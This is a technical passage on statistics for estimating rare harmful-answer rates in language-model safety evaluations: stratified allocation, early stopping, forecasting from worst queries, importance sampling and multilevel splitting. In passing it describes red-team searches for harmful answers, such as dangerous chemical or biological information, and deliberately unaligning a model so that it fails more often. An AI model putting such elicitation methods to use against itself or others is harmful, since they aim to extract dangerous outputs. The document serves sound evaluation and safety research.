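The simplest safeguard is a minimum number of tests for every stratum, but that minimum has to be large to catch rare failures. An evaluator needs 598 tests in a stratum to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure when the rate is 0.5%, which comes to almost 24,000 tests across 40 hazard categories. A minimum of 150 is enough if the evaluator only needs to rule out rates above 2%.

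Another safeguard is to smooth the estimated failure rate so that it never reaches zero. The Beta priors that Kher and colleagues use do this. With r failures in n tests, the smoothed rate is

(α + r) / (α + β + n)

where α and β act like failures and passes that the evaluator counted before testing. Under the uniform prior both are 1, so 20 clean tests give a smoothed rate of 1/22, or 4.5%, and a standard deviation of 0.21. In the example with two equal categories, the quiet one would then get 34% of the tests. That is more than twice its ideal share, but it raises the variance of the total by only 16%. After 200 clean tests the smoothed rate is about 0.5%, close to the truth.

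The evaluator should use the smoothed rate only to allocate tests. After 20 clean tests, the 4.5% comes entirely from the prior.

Optstop, Pilditch's early-stopping software, is stricter when scores are near zero. When estimated performance is below 1%, it multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target. With the default target of 5 percentage points, the interval must be narrower than 1 point before testing can end. The software also requires five times stronger evidence that the interval has stopped shrinking.

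In an appendix, Pilditch tests multipliers of 1, 5, 10 and 50 on synthetic pass/fail data with up to 2,000 attempts. At the lowest success rate, 0.65% in the generated data, optstop with a multiplier of 1 (no extra caution) stopped after 120 attempts and estimated 2.7%. With a multiplier of 5, it stopped after 910 attempts and estimated 0.8%. The larger multipliers used 1,590 to 1,920 attempts and were little more accurate. At success rates of 10% and above, the multiplier made almost no difference.

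These results support the multiplier but not the default trigger, because Pilditch set the trigger at 10% for this experiment. With the default of 1%, an estimate of 2.7% might not activate the rule, and optstop could still stop after 120 attempts.

The rule also protects only low scores. If an evaluator scores each safe answer as 1, a fairly safe model scores close to 100%, where optstop applies no extra caution. A safety evaluation should therefore score failures as 1. Even then, the group model keeps every item's rate between 0.25% and 99.75%, so it can't estimate a rate of one in 10,000 no matter how long the evaluation runs. Pilditch also warns that intervals near zero may contain the true value less often than stated.

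### Searching for failures and estimating their rate

A red team can prove that a fault exists, but the share of its attempts that succeed does not measure how often the system fails in use. That share also depends on when the team stops.

Suppose a red team makes 150 unsuccessful attempts, then gets one harmful answer, then tries 49 variations, of which 30 work. It has succeeded in 31 of 200 attempts, or 15.5%. If it had stopped at the first success, its success rate against the same model would have been 1 in 151, or 0.7%.

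A search that finds no failures doesn't give a failure rate either. The 3/n bound applies to random samples, so 500 search attempts that find no failures don't show that the rate is below 0.6%. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that optimized searches can find failures too rare ever to occur in use. Such searches can also miss common failures by testing the wrong inputs.

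Inverse-probability weights can turn search results into a rate only if the search drew its tests from a fixed list with known probabilities. Otherwise, the evaluator needs a separate random sample. The search can still help by defining the strata. Suppose a red team finds that the model often fails on a particular kind of request, and a filter shows that 0.2% of logged traffic is of this kind. The evaluator tests 100 of these requests at random and sees 30 failures. They also test 1,500 requests from the rest of the traffic and see none. The estimated failure rate is

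0.002 × 30% + 0.998 × 0% = 0.06%

The upper bound for the rest of the traffic is 3/1,500, or 0.2%, so the total failure rate could be as high as about 0.26% even if the 30% is exact. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about requests the red team had no reason to examine.

### Forecasting from the worst queries

The relative error of a directly measured failure rate is about one over the square root of the number of failures observed. Reducing the error to 10% takes about 100 failures, which means about 10 million tests if the rate is one in 100,000. Several methods are designed to need fewer tests.

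Jones and colleagues use a small test to forecast what will happen in a much larger deployment. They first estimate each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They then take the ten highest probabilities and extend the pattern among them to larger numbers of queries.

The forecast assumes that −log p follows a power law in n, where p is the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. Suppose one query in 100 has a probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. This tenfold increase in n multiplies −log p by two thirds, from 6 to 4, and under a power law each further tenfold increase does the same. The forecast is therefore 10^−2.67, or 0.2%, for one query in 10,000, and 10^−1.78, or 1.7%, for one in 100,000. The evaluator can make this forecast without observing a failure, as long as they can calculate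 the probabilities from the model's output.

They checked the forecasts against sets of up to 90,000 queries designed to elicit dangerous chemical or biological information. In most of these tests, they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten, and its forecasts were too low 72% of the time.

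When harmful answers can take many forms, the evaluator has to estimate their probabilities by repeated sampling, and a pilot may again miss rare failures. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues took 100 answers per query, and raised this to 500 for substances where fewer than ten queries had produced any failure. They suggest saving money by dropping queries that are unlikely to be among the worst. The evaluator should then re-estimate the top probabilities from new answers, because a query can reach the top ten partly through chance in the early results.

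The forecasts can also guide a search. Jones and colleagues used them to decide whether a cheap or an expensive model should write the attack queries. Choosing by forecast was correct in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always using the model that was more often the better choice. When one choice was more than a hundred times better than the other, choosing by forecast was correct 79% of the time.

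The method assumes that the pattern continues beyond the tested queries and that users will send the same kinds of queries as the evaluator. Evaluators can't test either assumption before release. The first could fail if a small group of unusual queries behaves differently from the ten worst in the test, and the second will fail if attackers adapt to the model.

### Sampling from a less safe version

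*Importance sampling* makes failures common and then corrects for having done so. Angell and colleagues alter a model so that it gives harmful answers more often, and sample answers from this version. They give each harmful answer the weight

(probability under the original model) / (probability under the altered model)

and divide the sum of the weights by the number of samples. If the altered model gives an answer one time in 10, and the original gives it one time in 10,000, each occurrence counts as 0.001 of a failure. The estimate is unbiased if the altered model can produce every harmful answer that the original can. This is the rule for unequal selection probabilities, applied to answers instead of test items.

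An earlier version of the idea searched for inputs that trigger the behaviour. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) found that such estimates tend to be zero when the search finds no such input. The paper's alternative fits a distribution to the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, and estimates the rare probability from that distribution.

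Angell and colleagues report that their method matches direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples are enough for probabilities around one in 10,000. Their reference values can't fully support the second claim, because they come from only 10,000 direct samples per request. At a failure rate of one in 10,000, that many samples would produce one failure on average and none 37% of the time. The comparison leaves out requests with no failures, so the remaining reference values are too high on average. Even at one in 1,000, a reference based on ten failures has a 95% interval from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², far too low for direct sampling to confirm.

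In practice, the most important assumption is that the altered model fails in the same ways as the original. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls a violation of this assumption *under-coverage*. Suppose the original model fails once in 10,000 answers, half the time in way A and half in way B. The altered model often fails in way A but fails in way B only once in a million answers. In 999 of 1,000 evaluations with 1,000 samples each, way B never appears, and the estimate looks precise but is about half the true rate. In the remaining one, a single way B failure with a weight of 50 raises the estimate to about 5%, 500 times too high. The estimate is still unbiased because the rare large overestimate offsets the many underestimates.

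A precise estimate of the probability of a harmful answer to one request may also be a poor guide to similar requests. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to attack the target model. For one request to Qwen2.5-7B, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from 0.02% to 45% with the worst rewording. Measuring how often a model gives harmful answers in use therefore still requires a random sample of requests.

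### Reaching a rare failure in steps

*Multilevel splitting* divides a rare event into steps that are each fairly common. Suppose a response leads to a failure only if it passes two warning signs on the way. The evaluator starts 1,000 responses, and 100 reach the first sign. They restart 1,000 responses from copies of those 100, and 100 reach the second sign. They restart 1,000 from copies of these, and 100 end in failure. The estimated failure rate is

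0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

Sampling 3,000 complete responses directly would produce about three failures, with a relative error of 58%. If the restarted responses behave like independent draws, splitting reduces the error to about 16%. The real gain is smaller, because responses restarted from the same beginning tend to turn out alike.

Liu, Didier and colleagues use a version called Weighted Ensemble, which moves effort during the run and stays unbiased:

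1. The evaluator starts N responses, each with a weight of 1/N.
2. After every few words, they pause and group the partial responses by how likely each seems to end in failure.
3. They decide how many responses to continue in each group. Every group that contains a response must keep at least one.
4. They choose these at random within the group, in proportion to weight, and divide the group's total weight equally among them.
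5. At the end, they add up the weights of the responses that the judge counts as failures.

For example, if 10 of 1,000 responses look dangerous, the evaluator can run 500 continuations from that group, each with a weight of 0.01 / 500 = 0.00002. The group's total weight is still 0.01, so the extra continuations don't make failures seem more common. Liu, Didier and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased for any grouping and any allocation that follow these rules.

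They tested the method on a small model that writes children's stories. For one prompt, about 1.24 in 100,000 of its stories counted as toxic. Each run had a budget of 14,336 samples. The table's first row is calculated from the reference rate, and the other rows are from their experiments.

| Method | Average estimate per 100,000 | Standard deviation between runs | Runs that report zero |
|---|---|---|---|
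| Direct sampling | 1.24 | 2.94 | 84% |
| Splitting, grouped first by the model's internal activations | 1.29 | 2.00 | 3% |
| Splitting, grouped only by the toxicity score so far | 1.86 | 4.79 | 6% |
| Splitting, grouped at random | 2.14 | 7.00 | 91% |
| Importance sampling, as in Angell and colleagues | 1.67 | 3.72 | 11% |

The best version halves the variance of direct sampling and rarely reports zero. But its standard deviation is still about one and a half times the true rate, so a single run is a poor estimate. With a bad grouping, splitting is worse than direct sampling. The averages don't establish which method is most accurate, because the reference rate comes from only 13 failures in about 1.05 million samples, so its relative error is about 28%.

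On a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, failures in three hazard categories were much more common, at 0.25% to 3.8%. The average estimates from five runs were 14% to 26% away from the reference, compared with 31% to 129% for importance sampling.

Splitting has another advantage when the definition of a failure changes after the run. On a different story prompt, Liu, Didier and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold and reused their existing samples. At the lowest threshold, splitting's estimates were 1% to 14% away from the reference, while estimates from the two methods that concentrate on the original failures were about 60% too low.

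The grouping is the weak point, because if a kind of failure shows no early sign, its beginnings look harmless and get few continuations. The estimate remains unbiased over many runs, but nothing in a single run's results would show that it had missed such a failure.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested splitting at much lower rates, from one in a billion to one in 100,000. They estimated how often a random input makes a particular word or word fragment the model's top prediction. Their models had only one to four layers, so they could use reference values from about 4.3 billion inputs. Even that many inputs give only about four occurrences at the lowest rate.

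In their comparison, the methods that search for inputs often gave estimates of zero for the rarest events. Wu and Hilton's activation-based method avoided zeros but overestimated, especially at the lowest rates. Parulekar and Liu apply splitting to a fitted model of the activations. Their estimates were closer to the truth on average but varied more from one target to another, and they attribute some serious underestimates to a poor fit in the tails. Proving that the splitting estimator is unbiased can't fix this, because its accuracy depends on the fitted distribution.

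Splitting generally did better when the penalties for overestimates and underestimates were about equal, and the older method did better when the penalty for underestimates was much larger. An evaluator using either method for a safety decision should choose the penalties before seeing the estimates.

### Evidence for trusting an adaptive method

The most useful test would be a simulation with a known failure rate, like those used to test Bayesian stopping rules, but with very rare failures. Researchers could plant these, for example by making a test system fail at random on one in 100,000 requests. Besides bias and coverage, they should measure how far the estimates from single runs are from the true rate, and how often those estimates are zero. Averages over 40 runs aren't enough, because a developer usually gets only one run.

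Some planted failures should be ones that the altered model rarely produces or that give no early sign. A method that performs well only when the kind of failure is known in advance may still help a red team, but its interval shouldn't count as evidence that a model is safe.

Evaluators also need to measure the judge's mistakes. When the true failure rate is one in 100,000, a judge that wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000 produces ten false alarms for every real failure. People should check the flagged answers and a sample of those the judge passed.

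A final test is to publish a forecast before release and compare it with a random sample of real traffic afterwards. None of the experiments above did this. Until someone does, the safest course for a release decision is to reserve a fixed random sample for each hazard category and report the 3/n bound for any category with no failures in its sample. The evaluator can then use the rest of the budget for adaptive methods, but should not replace that bound with their estimates.
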